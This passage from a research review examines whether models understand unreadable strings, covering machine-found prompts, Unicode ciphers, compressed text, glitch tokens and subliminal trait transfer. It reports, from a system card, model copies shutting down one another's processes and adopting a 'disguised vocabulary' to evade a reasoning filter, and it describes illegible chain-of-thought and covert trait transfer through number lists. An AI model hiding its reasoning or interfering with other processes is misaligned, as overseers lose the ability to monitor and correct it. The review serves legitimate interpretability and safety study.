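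The two results are compatible and agree on the main point. Duan and colleagues also measured the importance of each token and found that tokens from the original text mattered more than the rest. They explain that models filter out the noise, pick out the relevant words and infer how those words relate. They add that this inference depends on the question that follows, so a string may behave differently in an unrelated context. Such strings are features in the sense that many models can use them, but the evidence does not show that they form a language with its own vocabulary.

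The gain from the search over shuffled words remains unexplained. Some of it may come from placing related words side by side again, since order within these strings matters, and some from foreign words or fragments that carry part of the original meaning. A third possibility is that the added tokens follow conventions of their own. Duan and colleagues' results do not distinguish between these explanations.

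One of their experiments bears on that third possibility. They searched for unreadable versions of 1,333 arithmetic problems, trained four models on them, and tested the models on 654 new unreadable problems. These models solved 31.8 percent of the new problems. Models trained on the readable versions solved 20.6 percent, and models trained with random tokens in place of the problems solved 11.9 percent. So the unreadable problems share something that a model can learn from one group and apply to another.

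This is the best evidence in these studies for shared rules, but the rules could be simple, such as "ignore code fragments" and "put the words back in order". Researchers could test this by training a control group of models on shuffled problems with random clutter. If that group matched the 31.8 percent, those two rules would be enough to explain the result.

### Instructions that carry no content

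Unreadable strings can also improve a model's performance without describing the task. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports that cutting clear worked examples down to apparent gibberish can improve results on various tasks. Those strings are known to come from human text, because they are what remains of it after the deletions.

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for instructions unrelated to the task. Most were readable and involved a persona or ritual. But in one experiment they asked for strings of mostly digits, punctuation and unnatural consonant clusters, with only as much English as was needed to specify the answer's format. They tested these on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

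Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2 percent with the gibberish, about the same as with the readable but irrelevant instructions (54.4 percent) and well above its score with the best standard prompt (41.1 percent). The reported scores fit a test of 90 questions, so the gap between the gibberish and the standard prompt would be about 13 questions. Not all the models showed this gain. OLMo-3-7B scored 35.6 percent with the gibberish and 34.4 percent with the best standard prompt, and the two smallest models did clearly worse with the gibberish.

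Some of the gain may come from the English left in the prompt, since an instruction about the answer's format can affect both how a model responds and whether the scoring program recognises its choice. A natural control would be to test the English part alone.

Gibberish was much worse at conveying a specific instruction. When the researchers searched for prompts that would make Qwen3.5-27B always choose option A, the readable but irrelevant prompts succeeded 99.7 percent of the time, while the gibberish ones succeeded 56.7 percent of the time. So a string can shift a model's general behaviour without having a meaning precise enough to count as a word.

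Even the readable instructions transferred poorly. With an instruction that the researchers had found for OLMo-3-7B, that model scored 89.7 percent on school arithmetic problems, but Qwen3.5-0.8B scored only 37.8 percent. The Qwen model scored 53.2 percent with an instruction found for it. The twins, by contrast, worked in most of the models that Melamed and colleagues tried. This difference makes sense if strings transfer when they carry human content that other models also recognise, but not when they exploit the quirks of one model.

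### Shared pieces, separate finds

Machine-found prompts share some pieces. "Wiki" recurs across separate searches, keywords can be replaced by others with related meanings, and training on one set of strings helps with the next. But every shared piece that researchers have traced to a meaning got that meaning from a human language. Most of the remaining tokens can be removed, can be loosely replaced, or are specific to one string. On present evidence, these prompts are separate discoveries built largely from human language, without a vocabulary of their own.

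The studies also offer little evidence that shared words and rules can predict which new prompts will work. Duan and colleagues had to run a new search for each new meaning, as did Cherepanova and Zou. None of these studies reports deriving a codebook from one group of strings and then using it, unchanged, to write new prompts that worked at the first attempt. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues came closest, but they replaced one token at a time in a string that a search had already found, and the new token's meaning only weakly predicted the result.

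The random-map view fits the evidence no better, because it cannot easily explain why strings from Vicuna work in Gemini Pro, or why "Toronto" leads to "Canada". It may still describe some of the fillers and some of the strings that work in only one model, since a search that keeps whatever raises its score will pick up accidental pieces along with meaningful ones.

The conclusion about independent languages is less certain, because nearly all the searches began with a text, an answer or a task that people had chosen, and kept strings that reproduced it. Such a search favours human words whenever they help, and it can stop at the first string that succeeds. It could miss a consistent language elsewhere in the input space, particularly one whose words had effects that no researcher thought to test for.

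## Unreadable text that models read without any search

Much of the order in strings found by an automatic search can come from the search itself. That objection does not apply to text that a fixed rule produces, or that a model writes in one go, when another model understands it at the first attempt. Researchers have reported both kinds since 2025. Both do better than machine-found prompts on the tests of combination and prediction, so most of the dispute is about whether their meaning comes from human languages.

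### English in Byzantine musical notation

In *À la recherche du sens perdu*, Erziev (2025) replaced the letters of an English instruction with rare symbols and checked whether language models still followed it. The method relies on Unicode, the standard list that gives every character a number. Computers usually store these numbers in UTF-8, a format that uses one byte for an English letter and up to four for rarer characters.

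The letter "a" is number 97, or 01100001 when written as the eight bits of a byte. Unicode's block of Byzantine musical symbols starts at 118,784. Adding 97 gives 118,881, which UTF-8 stores as four bytes. The eight bits of the original letter end up in the last two bytes, shown here in bold: 11110000 10011101 100000**01** 10**100001**.

| Letter | Its number | New number | The four bytes of the new symbol |
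|---|---|---|---|
| a | 97 | 118,881 | 11110000 10011101 100000**01** 10**100001** |
| b | 98 | 118,882 | 11110000 10011101 100000**01** 10**100010** |
| z | 122 | 118,906 | 11110000 10011101 100000**01** 10**111010** |

All 26 lower-case letters share the first three bytes. The fourth is always the letter's own number plus 64.

Starting from another block gives another encoding. Erziev considered 4,342 encodings, covering nearly every block of 256 numbers in Unicode. The instruction was always "say abracadabra", given once by itself and once with the plain English hint "decipher". A reply counted as a success if it contained a word within three single-character changes of "abracadabra".

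Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, understood 301 of the encodings without the hint and about 1,300 with it, even with step-by-step reasoning turned off. These counts are probably minimums, because the model got only one attempt at each encoding with the hint and one without. Some other models were tested on only a subset, partly because of cost and usage limits. GPT-4o understood 14 of 1,416 encodings without the hint, and o1-mini understood 5 of 990. Two of the smallest models, Phi-3.5 mini and Qwen2.5 1.5B, were tested on the full set and understood none.

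Erziev was surprised by how much the working encodings differed between models, even within the Claude family. Only 57 of the 301 encodings that worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet also worked with the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But far fewer encodings worked with that version in total, so the overlap could not have been large. The table compares the overlaps with what chance would produce if each model's successes were a random selection from the 4,342.

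| Model | Encodings understood without the hint | Also understood by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | 177 | 128 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 93 | 57 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90 | 65 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 24 | 21 | 2 |

The overlaps are about ten times larger than chance would produce. The last row matters most because a different company, Alibaba, trained Qwen. A private code would be unlikely to work in both companies' models, so the cause is probably something the models share, such as similar training text or similar ways of splitting characters into tokens.

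### Why some encodings work

Erziev hypothesizes that this ability comes partly from the way tokenizers split rare characters. *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025) shows that o200k, the tokenizer GPT-4o uses, splits the Byzantine symbol for "a" into three tokens. The symbols for nearly all other lower-case letters have the same first two tokens and differ only in the third.

Models can already read words padded with filler, such as "a!b!r!a!", so they might ignore the repeated tokens and undo a simple shift of the alphabet. Erziev calls this explanation "pure speculation" because the developers of some of the best-performing models keep their tokenisers secret. Erziev also doubts that tokenisation is the whole cause.

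Another experiment put the letter's bits at the front of the symbol instead of the end. The symbols carried the same information and followed an equally regular rule, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate was only 0.9 percent. A general ability to read any consistent code should not depend so heavily on where the bits are.

The only successful rule Erziev describes from this experiment multiplies each letter's Unicode number by 256, which turns "a" into the Chinese character 愀. The same garbling occurs when a program reads English text stored in two-byte units but takes each pair of bytes in the wrong order. Such text exists on the web, so the model may well have learned to read it from its training data.

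The Byzantine encoding is harder to trace. *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded six messages almost perfectly with a shift of 118,784. Ordinary shifts worked less well as they got further from zero, and shifts one or two larger than 118,784 did not work. The model therefore seems to have learned which final byte stands for which letter. The article finds no explanation for how training would have taught this.

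One possible source is a Unicode block called Tags, which copies the basic English characters in order and is normally invisible on screen. The tag version of "a" ends in the same two bytes as the Byzantine version. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales contain tag letters, so ordinary web text includes some examples. Erziev cites an earlier observation that language models can interpret these characters. The link to the Byzantine symbols is a guess, but researchers could test it by training a small model with and without tag characters.

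In all 4,342 encodings, the final byte of a lower-case letter is the letter's number plus 64. A model that has learned this relation could use it in many blocks, as long as the tokenizer leaves the final byte visible. The 301 successes are therefore better described as variants of one cipher than as separate languages.

### What separates a cipher from a language

A cipher rewrites an existing language by a rule that someone with the key can reverse, and it leaves the grammar and the meanings of the words unchanged. Choosing one of the 4,342 encodings takes about 12 bits of information, and that choice fixes the spelling of every English word. A new language needs a codebook that grows with its vocabulary. As calculated earlier, a list of 1,000 arbitrary three-token words takes about 47,000 bits.

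The size of the key also helps to rule out coincidence. An alphabet of 26 letters can be rearranged in 26! ways, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so specifying the key takes about 88 bits. Several keys can each turn a short text into a different readable message. *ALICE* (2025), which describes a neural network trained to solve such ciphers, notes that English texts of fewer than about 30 characters generally have no unique solution. The network often made five or more errors on texts that short, but at about 75 characters it made at most one error in over 90 percent of cases.

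"Say abracadabra" has only 15 characters. A model could hardly decipher an arbitrary alphabet from so little text, although the repeated letters in "abracadabra" might help it guess. A regular shift is much easier to work out because its key is a single number. The six longer messages in the article on Byzantine notation make a lucky guess less likely.

Earlier results suggest that models read ciphers best when their training included similar ones. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-4 on ciphers that move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded at least half of the messages for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common on the web, and under 3 percent for every other shift. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that newer models did better on some simple substitutions, but most still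 scored close to zero on more complex ciphers, even after seeing worked examples.

In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) randomly swapped the letters of ten existing languages to create languages that no model could have seen. French, for example, became "Gerestal", which has French grammar and word order but unfamiliar spellings. The researchers gave 150 texts based on five of the languages to GPT-5.1 and asked it to identify each text's language and type of cipher, decipher the text, and translate it into English.

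GPT-5.1 failed at every step. It consistently guessed that the text based on French, Hindi, Turkish or Telugu was English, and its deciphered versions had almost nothing in common with the originals. In separate translation tests across the ten languages, the average score was 26 out of 100 without help and 42 when Bafna and colleagues supplied word meanings, example translations and notes on grammar. The score for the original languages was 61. Stronger models have appeared since, and some may be able to break the cipher.

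This result shows a gap in the size argument. The input space contains enormously many consistent languages, because every rearrangement of the alphabet turns English into one. But the strings of such a language have stable, predictable meanings only for a reader who has the key. GPT-5.1 had no key to Gerestal, so the language's consistency did not make it meaningful to the model. Supporters of an independent language need to show that a model responds to its words as words, which is a much stronger claim than that the strings follow a rule.

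### Documents rewritten for another model

The second case has no fixed key. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress documents for other language models to read. They told the models to ignore the grammar of any single language and pick the densest words from all of them. The models could replace phrases with symbols or emoji, but had to keep every detail. The researchers call the resulting texts BabelTele.

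They report that BabelTele kept 99.5 percent of a text's meaning at 27.9 percent of its original length. They measured meaning mainly by having a model answer questions about the text, so the figure means that the model answered almost as accurately from the shortened version as from the original. Details that none of the questions covered could have been lost without lowering the score.

BabelTele is much less predictable to language models than ordinary prose. For Llama-3-8B, the average perplexity was 9.6 for the original texts, 11.3 for readable summaries and 176.6 for BabelTele. Across eight models, BabelTele's perplexity was 14 to 22 times that of the originals. University students found BabelTele more difficult than the original text and answered questions less accurately with it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy remained high. This comparison used only ten passages, with three questions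 each.

The students were also at a disadvantage because BabelTele mixes several languages and specialist notations. A fairer comparison would use people who know those languages and have had time to practise. One published example, a compressed Chinese court judgment about the sale of a house, contains the phrase "π&Δ1 sign K for", followed by a picture of a house. Every part of the phrase comes from an existing human convention, though it looks like an invented code. American law students commonly write π for plaintiff, Δ for defendant and K for contract, so the phrase means that the plaintiff and the first defendant signed a contract for the house.

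Zhu and colleagues also had six models answer 214 questions about texts that each of them had compressed. Accuracy depended heavily on which model had compressed the text. With texts compressed by GPT-5.4, the models kept between 95.6 and 99.5 percent of their normal accuracy. With texts compressed by Kimi, a Chinese model, they kept between 73.8 and 80.8 percent.

None of the six models did better with its own texts than with GPT-5.4's, which suggests that they don't each write in a private language. Kimi, for example, kept only about 74 percent of its accuracy on its own texts but 96 percent on GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4's texts are easier for models to read partly because it compresses less. In a separate test, it removed about 75 percent of the text, while Gemini 3.1 Pro removed more than 95 percent. But length can't be the whole explanation, since all six models did better with Gemini's texts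 than with Kimi's.

Unreadability may contribute little to BabelTele's success. On a test of memory for long conversations, readable summaries kept 94.2 percent of normal accuracy and BabelTele kept 96.5 percent, using almost the same number of tokens. BabelTele's advantage was greater under stronger compression. That helps save space, but models can do so by borrowing dense words and symbols from existing languages, without inventing new languages.

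### The card puzzle in Anthropic's system card

Models also write hard-to-read text without being asked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights but have different safeguards, describes an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from the models' training. In a few reinforcement learning tasks, the model's long reasoning came to include invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emoji. The model typically returned to more normal language shortly before using a tool or replying to a person.

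The system card includes an extreme example from a card puzzle, from near the end of training. In most of the long attempts at this puzzle, the reasoning started in understandable language and gradually became incomprehensible. The excerpt is a dense string of card symbols, arrows, hyphens and skulls. Anthropic calls it "illegible reasoning" rather than a language, and reports no clear evidence of unexpected coherent goals in the transcripts.

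The idea of a private language came from readers. The blog post *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* reproduces the passage, and its author is uneasy that the models were "seemingly inventing their own internal language". But the author leans towards compression as the explanation, partly because the model switches back to ordinary language when it presents its results.

Parts of the excerpt are easy to decode. "J♥→Q♠" moves the jack of hearts onto the queen of spades, and "7♣→8♥" the seven of clubs onto the eight of hearts. Both moves follow the rule of FreeCell and similar games, in which a card goes onto the next higher card of the opposite colour. The text marks sets of three stored cards as "FULL", so the puzzle seems to have three storage spaces. When a plan needs to store four cards at once, the word "FOUR" appears with a row of skulls, presumably because the plan has failed. The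 excerpt also contains the German word "verdammt" ("damn").

This decoding covers only part of one excerpt, and some of the rest is still unclear. But the parts that can be checked mix English, German and standard card notation, as a player's hurried notes might. They also pass a modest version of the prediction test, because someone who knows the game can check whether each move is legal.

The same document describes several copies of the model that were accidentally sharing a workspace while they worked on maths problems. They began shutting down one another's processes, and some decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary" because they mistakenly believed that a filter was reacting to keywords in their reasoning. New names for familiar things work like a codebook for an existing language. Anthropic does not report what the names were or whether the copies used them consistently.

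### Shorthand or drift

Ciphers and shorthand explain most of these cases, but some strange reasoning text is neither. One participant in the discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The words are English, but their meaning is unclear, and repeating a word does not save space. The participant attributes such phrases to drift, in which a model's style gradually changes because nothing in training keeps it close to human writing. Another participant compares unreadable reasoning to personal shorthand that has evolved until nobody else can follow it.

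Drift is the more promising possibility for the independent-language view. If "illusions" came to have a stable meaning that no English speaker could work out, the model would have made a new word from an old spelling. Enough of these words, with rules for combining them, would form a language whose meanings did not come from English. Reinforcement learning rewards the answers that follow the strange text, so it could strengthen a new convention that helped the model reach correct answers.

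For the same reason, this kind of reasoning text is not an unconstrained input as this report uses the term. A language that developed in it would show that training can create a language, but not that one exists among inputs that training never covered.

Researchers could test for drift by collecting many uses of a strange word, proposing a meaning, and predicting what the model will do when the word appears in new reasoning. They could also replace the word with plain English that has the proposed meaning. If the model performed just as well, the proposed meaning would probably be right. If performance dropped, and an equally long paraphrase of ordinary reasoning caused no such drop, the word would have some effect that the proposed meaning didn't capture.

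## What training leaves behind on inputs it never covered

Reward can't directly shape a model's behaviour on unconstrained inputs, as it can the model's reasoning text. But each adjustment to the shared weights also changes outputs that nobody was checking. Any order that training creates on unconstrained inputs, including an independent language if one exists, must arise as a side effect of these adjustments. The most direct evidence about such inputs comes from other behaviour that training produced without aiming at it.

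### Tokens that training hardly touched

Glitch tokens are tokens that make a model behave oddly, usually because they hardly appeared in its training text. Developers often build a tokenizer from one sample of text and train the model on another, so a string that is common only in the first sample can get a token that almost never appears in the second.

The Reddit user davidjl123 posted 163,477 times in a forum where people count upwards, which is probably why " davidjl", with a leading space, became a single token. Willison (2023) reports in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 wrote "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" when told to repeat the string.

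Many models have one table of numbers for reading tokens and another for predicting them. Land and Bartolo, who cite earlier work by Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), explain that training doesn't correct a token's row in the reading table until the token appears in a training text. Until then, the row stays near its small starting values or shrinks towards zero, so what the model does with the token depends partly on chance.

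In the prediction table, by contrast, training changes even the rows of tokens that never occurred. Raising the probability of the correct token lowers the probability of all the others, so training pushes these rows in a shared direction, and the model learns never to write the unused tokens. The effect is the same for all of them and gives none of them a meaning of its own.

Much of the difference between models in the number of under-trained tokens comes from a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens among 993 candidates. OLMo v1.7 uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and they confirmed 178 among the same number of candidates.

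The odd replies are only sometimes repeatable. GPT-4's versions of " davidjl" vary but keep some of its letters. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models took the token " Nameeee" for an emoji on one occasion and a mathematical expression on another. Its meaning changes too much to pass even a test of repeatability.

Recent models still have glitch tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. They classed a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tests. Glitch tokens made up 17.2 percent of the vocabulary in Llama-3.1-8B and 11.9 percent in Qwen3.8-27B. These figures are much higher than Land and Bartolo's 0.1 to 1 percent because the definition is broader. It can include words that a model knows well but whose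 letters it miscounts.

Tang and colleagues then replaced each glitch token with smaller, ordinary tokens that spell the same text. This repaired 85.1 percent of the glitch tokens on average, without changing the models. In one example, a model given "fortawesome" as a single token described a game about building forts. Given "fort awesome", it described the icon library that the user meant. The smaller tokens also produced the relevant answer, without a space between the words.

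Tang and colleagues repaired more glitch tokens by searching for the best split of each one than by undoing the tokenizer's last join everywhere, which repaired only 37 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and 41 percent in Qwen3.8-27B. They used different prompts for the search and the final test, so the search's higher repair rate is not just a result of picking splits that happened to pass.

The repairs fit the inherited-structure view, since the model can handle the text once it is split into familiar pieces. The under-trained token itself is closer to what the random-map view describes. Neither is much evidence for a hidden language, because none of these studies reports glitch tokens that combine according to rules.

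### Patterns that people cannot see

Researchers who study image classifiers have had a similar dispute about adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the classifier give the wrong label. One explanation is that each network has its own accidental weak spots. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the alterations instead exploit real patterns in the training pictures. *Ignition Phase* (2025) describes these patterns as highly predictive but often meaningless to people or unnoticed by them.

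*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) defines these patterns. A feature is a number computed from a picture, and it is useful if it correlates with a label. It is *robust* if the correlation holds after a small change to the picture designed to fool the classifier, and *nonrobust* if such a change can make the feature indicate another label.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes the main experiment, in which researchers trained new networks on altered pictures with the wrong labels. For instance, they might alter a picture of a dog until a classifier took it for a cat, then label it "cat". In one version they chose the new labels at random, so that what a person could see in a picture gave no clue to its label. The networks could still learn from these pictures and use what they learned to classify ordinary ones. The alterations looked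 like noise, but they must have carried information about real cats.

These patterns are a clear case of order that people cannot read and nobody designed. The order is inherited from the training pictures, so the patterns should also work in other networks that learned from similar pictures. Machine-found prompts that contain pieces of human words often work across networks in the same way.

Later work limits the claim without overturning it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples do not use nonrobust features and are "bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites a 2023 argument that nonrobust features are shortcuts useful only for networks trained on labelled examples. Even where the features are real, the altered pictures remain close to ordinary ones, so they are only slightly outside the range that training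 constrains. A pattern for each label would also amount to a vocabulary at most, since a classifier that picks one label per picture cannot express a sentence.

### Traits that pass through numbers and noise

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from outputs unrelated to those traits. They told a teacher to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and discarded everything that was not a plain list. They then trained a copy of the original model on the remaining lists, and its preference for owls rose substantially.

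In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with cats in Qwen2.5-7B. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1 percent of answers, and the student did so in 91.1 percent. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, named the cat in 2.9 percent.

The numbers are probably not a secret way of writing "cat". Cloud and colleagues found that models could not reliably detect the trait in the data, even with many examples in their prompts. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano also failed to pass the trait to a student based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because both were developed from the same earlier version.

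Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared origin helps. If the student and teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on *any* output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the input. The reasoning is short when training reduces the squared difference between the outputs. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the table of rates at which the outputs for a given input change with each weight. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ. The student's step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

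Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer unless the two outputs are already the same. The input affects only J, so the argument holds even if the input is a list of numbers or pure noise. If the student and teacher had different starting weights, their outputs would differ for reasons unrelated to Δ, and the argument would fail.

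The clearest example uses small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each has ten outputs for the ten digits, plus some extra outputs. A teacher network learns the digits without using the extra outputs. A student network then learns to match only the teacher's extra outputs, on pictures of random noise. It never receives a picture of a digit, a label or the teacher's answers about digits. In Li and colleagues' version, the student then identified 75.2 percent of real digits, compared with 8.4 percent without this training. The student learned more from noise than when trained on real pictures of digits instead. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise activating more of the network's internal features.

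With different starting weights, their student scored 9.5 percent, about the same as guessing. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found that not all the starting weights have to be the same. A student with new random weights in both hidden layers could still learn to recognise digits, though less efficiently, if it had enough extra outputs to match. Students with one layer more or fewer than the teacher could also learn, as could a student that was a different type of network.

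Only the output layers had to start with matching weights. New random weights for the ten digit outputs kept the student at chance, and new weights for the extra outputs severely disrupted learning. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives one condition under which students move towards teachers and does not rule out others. It also fits Li and colleagues' failed case if their student's output layers had different starting weights too. A shared start does not guarantee success over many steps, however. When Brockers and colleagues made the last hidden layer very wide, accuracy collapsed although both networks started out identical.

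Accuracy also depended on the number of noise pictures. A student with a single extra output to match could reach about 83 percent accuracy if it received enough of them. With only 1,000 pictures in each round of training, accuracy levelled off at about 29 percent, no matter how many extra outputs the student matched.

These results are strong evidence that what a model has learned affects its outputs on inputs its training never covered. Random noise is about as unconstrained as an input can be. Learning to recognize digits still changed the network's extra outputs on noise so systematically that another network could recover the skill from them, even though nobody had trained those outputs.

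### Why the numbers are not a language

Training on the numbers changes the student's weights, and the preference for owls appears later, when someone asks about animals. The numbers don't act as a word for "owl", because a word should have its effect when it appears in a prompt.

The signal also has no known parts that keep a meaning of their own. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that earlier researchers destroyed it by shuffling the numbers within each list. They also tested whether the signal depends on associations the model learned from text. For example, a model that loves cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. If such associations carried the trait, adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student should weaken the transfer. Instead, the noise made the change in preference 1.9 times as large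 in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama.

Hadley and Gultepe conclude that the teacher acts much like a random network when it turns a preference into numbers. On this account, the lists from a teacher that loves lions need not resemble those from one that loves tigers. That alone would not disqualify them as a language, since the English words "lion" and "tiger" do not resemble each other either. But the lists also lack a shared part that means "love" and could be reused with a third animal. Hadley and Gultepe tested only one kind of added noise on two fairly small models, and they accept that it may not be the cause of transfer in unaltered models.

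*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote its data prevented nearly all of the transfer. But when Hadley and Gultepe trained a single direction on data from teachers that got their preference from a prompt, it did not reproduce the effect. Even if one direction is enough, it can make a preference stronger or weaker but has no parts to combine into sentences.

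In language models, the effect can also depend heavily on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Transfer was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. It also usually required the same background instructions in training and testing. One Qwen student chose the wolf in 50.4 percent of answers with its usual instructions and in 12.9 percent with none.

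One study found no transfer in Llama 3.1, although Hadley and Gultepe found nearly complete transfer for some animals in the same model. An effect this sensitive would fail the test of context. But this criticism does not apply to the digit experiments, because they did not use LoRA.

Li and colleagues varied the prompts that the cat-loving teacher replied to when writing training data. Students trained on its replies to random numbers chose the cat in 90.8 percent of answers, compared with 63.1 percent for gibberish and 34.3 percent for medical questions. So the teacher's replies to meaningless prompts carried more of the preference than its replies to meaningful ones. They carried it whatever the gibberish was, whereas in a vocabulary different strings mean different things.

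### What random strings set off

Most of the evidence so far comes from strings, tokens or outputs that researchers chose for a purpose. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead generated strings at random and measured behavioural tails, the rare and extreme replies that an average would hide.

For each string, they drew 200 random numbers and used them to pick 40 points in a small model's token table. They took the token nearest to each point and joined these tokens into a text, usually a jumble of scripts with no clear request. They then counted the replies that reached 20,000 tokens and those that were almost entirely repetitive. The repetition score is

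1 − D₂ × D₃ × D₄

where Dₙ is the share of different sequences among all sequences of n neighbouring tokens in the reply. A score of 0.99 or more counted as extreme.

Rare replies would take too many attempts to find by chance. When fewer than a tenth of the strings gave an extreme reply, the researchers kept the tenth that came closest, varied those strings slightly, and tried again. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by one-tenth. The table gives results for six of the ten open models, all using strings from the same small model.

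| Model | Replies of at least 20,000 tokens | Almost entirely repetitive replies |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.1% | 5.7% |

Two commercial models also produced replies of at least 20,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 for about 1.3 percent of strings and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for about 0.03 percent. A safety filter had blocked 73 percent of the original strings before Claude could answer them.

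These figures depend on how the researchers generate the strings, so none of them holds for random gibberish in general. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, 54.5 percent of replies were very long when the strings were based on its own token table, compared with 0.9 percent when they were based on the other model's.

The extreme replies repeat themselves in a few ways. In one, Qwen3.5-9B drafted a request for clarification, labelled it final, and drafted it again, over and over, until it reached the limit. In another, it repeated one sentence frame with more than 370 different concepts, from dragons to body parts. OLMo-3-7B copied a Korean syllable from the prompt thousands of times, then switched to a lion emoji.

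Endless repetition is regular but carries almost no meaning. It also follows a very simple rule, so a network biased towards simple functions might well produce it. If many strings lead to the same loop or the same request for clarification, accidental languages would be rarer than the earlier calculation suggested.

Fragments of human language still affected some replies. One string contained "sexkontakte", German for "sexual contacts", and GPT-OSS-20B produced repeated checks of whether its rules allowed an answer before refusing. Another string led Phi-4-reasoning to repeat a sentence about "ForCanBeConverted", a code fragment. Land and Bartolo had confirmed that a nearly identical token was under-trained in several other models. The fragment may not have caused the loop, however, because Phi-4-reasoning reached the limit with every string in the initial sample.

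The study scored only length and repetition, which limits it as a test for hidden languages. It would not have detected, for example, a string that reliably produced a short answer about birds. Short answers were common, with a median length of 66 tokens in one direct sample from OLMo-3-7B.

### How far the evidence should move an undecided reader

A small calculation with Bayes' rule can show which kinds of evidence matter most. It compares the three views as competing explanations of one collection of strings, and all its numbers are assumed for illustration.

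Suppose someone starts with a probability of 50 percent for the random-map view, 40 percent for the inherited-structure view and 10 percent for the independent-language view. They learn that the strings have stable effects. They consider this unlikely on a random map (0.05) and equally likely on the other two views (0.9 each). Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure:

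- random map: 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025
- inherited structure: 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36
- independent language: 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.475, gives about 5, 76 and 19 percent. The probability of the independent-language view has nearly doubled, but so has that of the inherited-structure view.

Next, researchers trace the effects to pieces of human words, as they did with the keywords in machine-found prompts. Suppose the probability of this finding is 0.1 on a random map, 0.8 with inherited structure and 0.2 with an independent language. The new products are 0.0025, 0.288 and 0.018, or about 1, 93 and 6 percent of their total.

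Other starting points lead to different results. Each cell below lists the percentages for random map, inherited structure and independent language, in that order.

| Starting probabilities | After stable effects | After tracing them to human words |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 40 / 10 | 5 / 76 / 19 | 1 / 93 / 6 |
| 80 / 19 / 1 | 18 / 78 / 4 | 3 / 96 / 1 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 3 / 49 / 49 | 1 / 80 / 20 |
| 20 / 30 / 50 | 1 / 37 / 62 | 0.3 / 70 / 29 |

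Stable effects count against a random map by a factor of 18, but they don't distinguish inherited structure from an independent language. Tracing the effects to human words favours inherited structure over an independent language by a factor of four. Someone who was at first more than four times as confident in an independent language as in inherited structure would still find an independent language more likely.

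A failed attempt to trace the effects would be evidence against inherited structure. The probabilities of failure under the three hypotheses are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, which turn the first reader's 5, 76 and 19 percent into about 14, 43 and 43 percent. But the 0.2, which is the figure for inherited structure, may be too low. Subliminal learning is an orderly effect of training that nobody has traced to human words, yet it is not a language. If tracing failed half the time for inherited structure, the result would be about 8, 66 and 26 percent.

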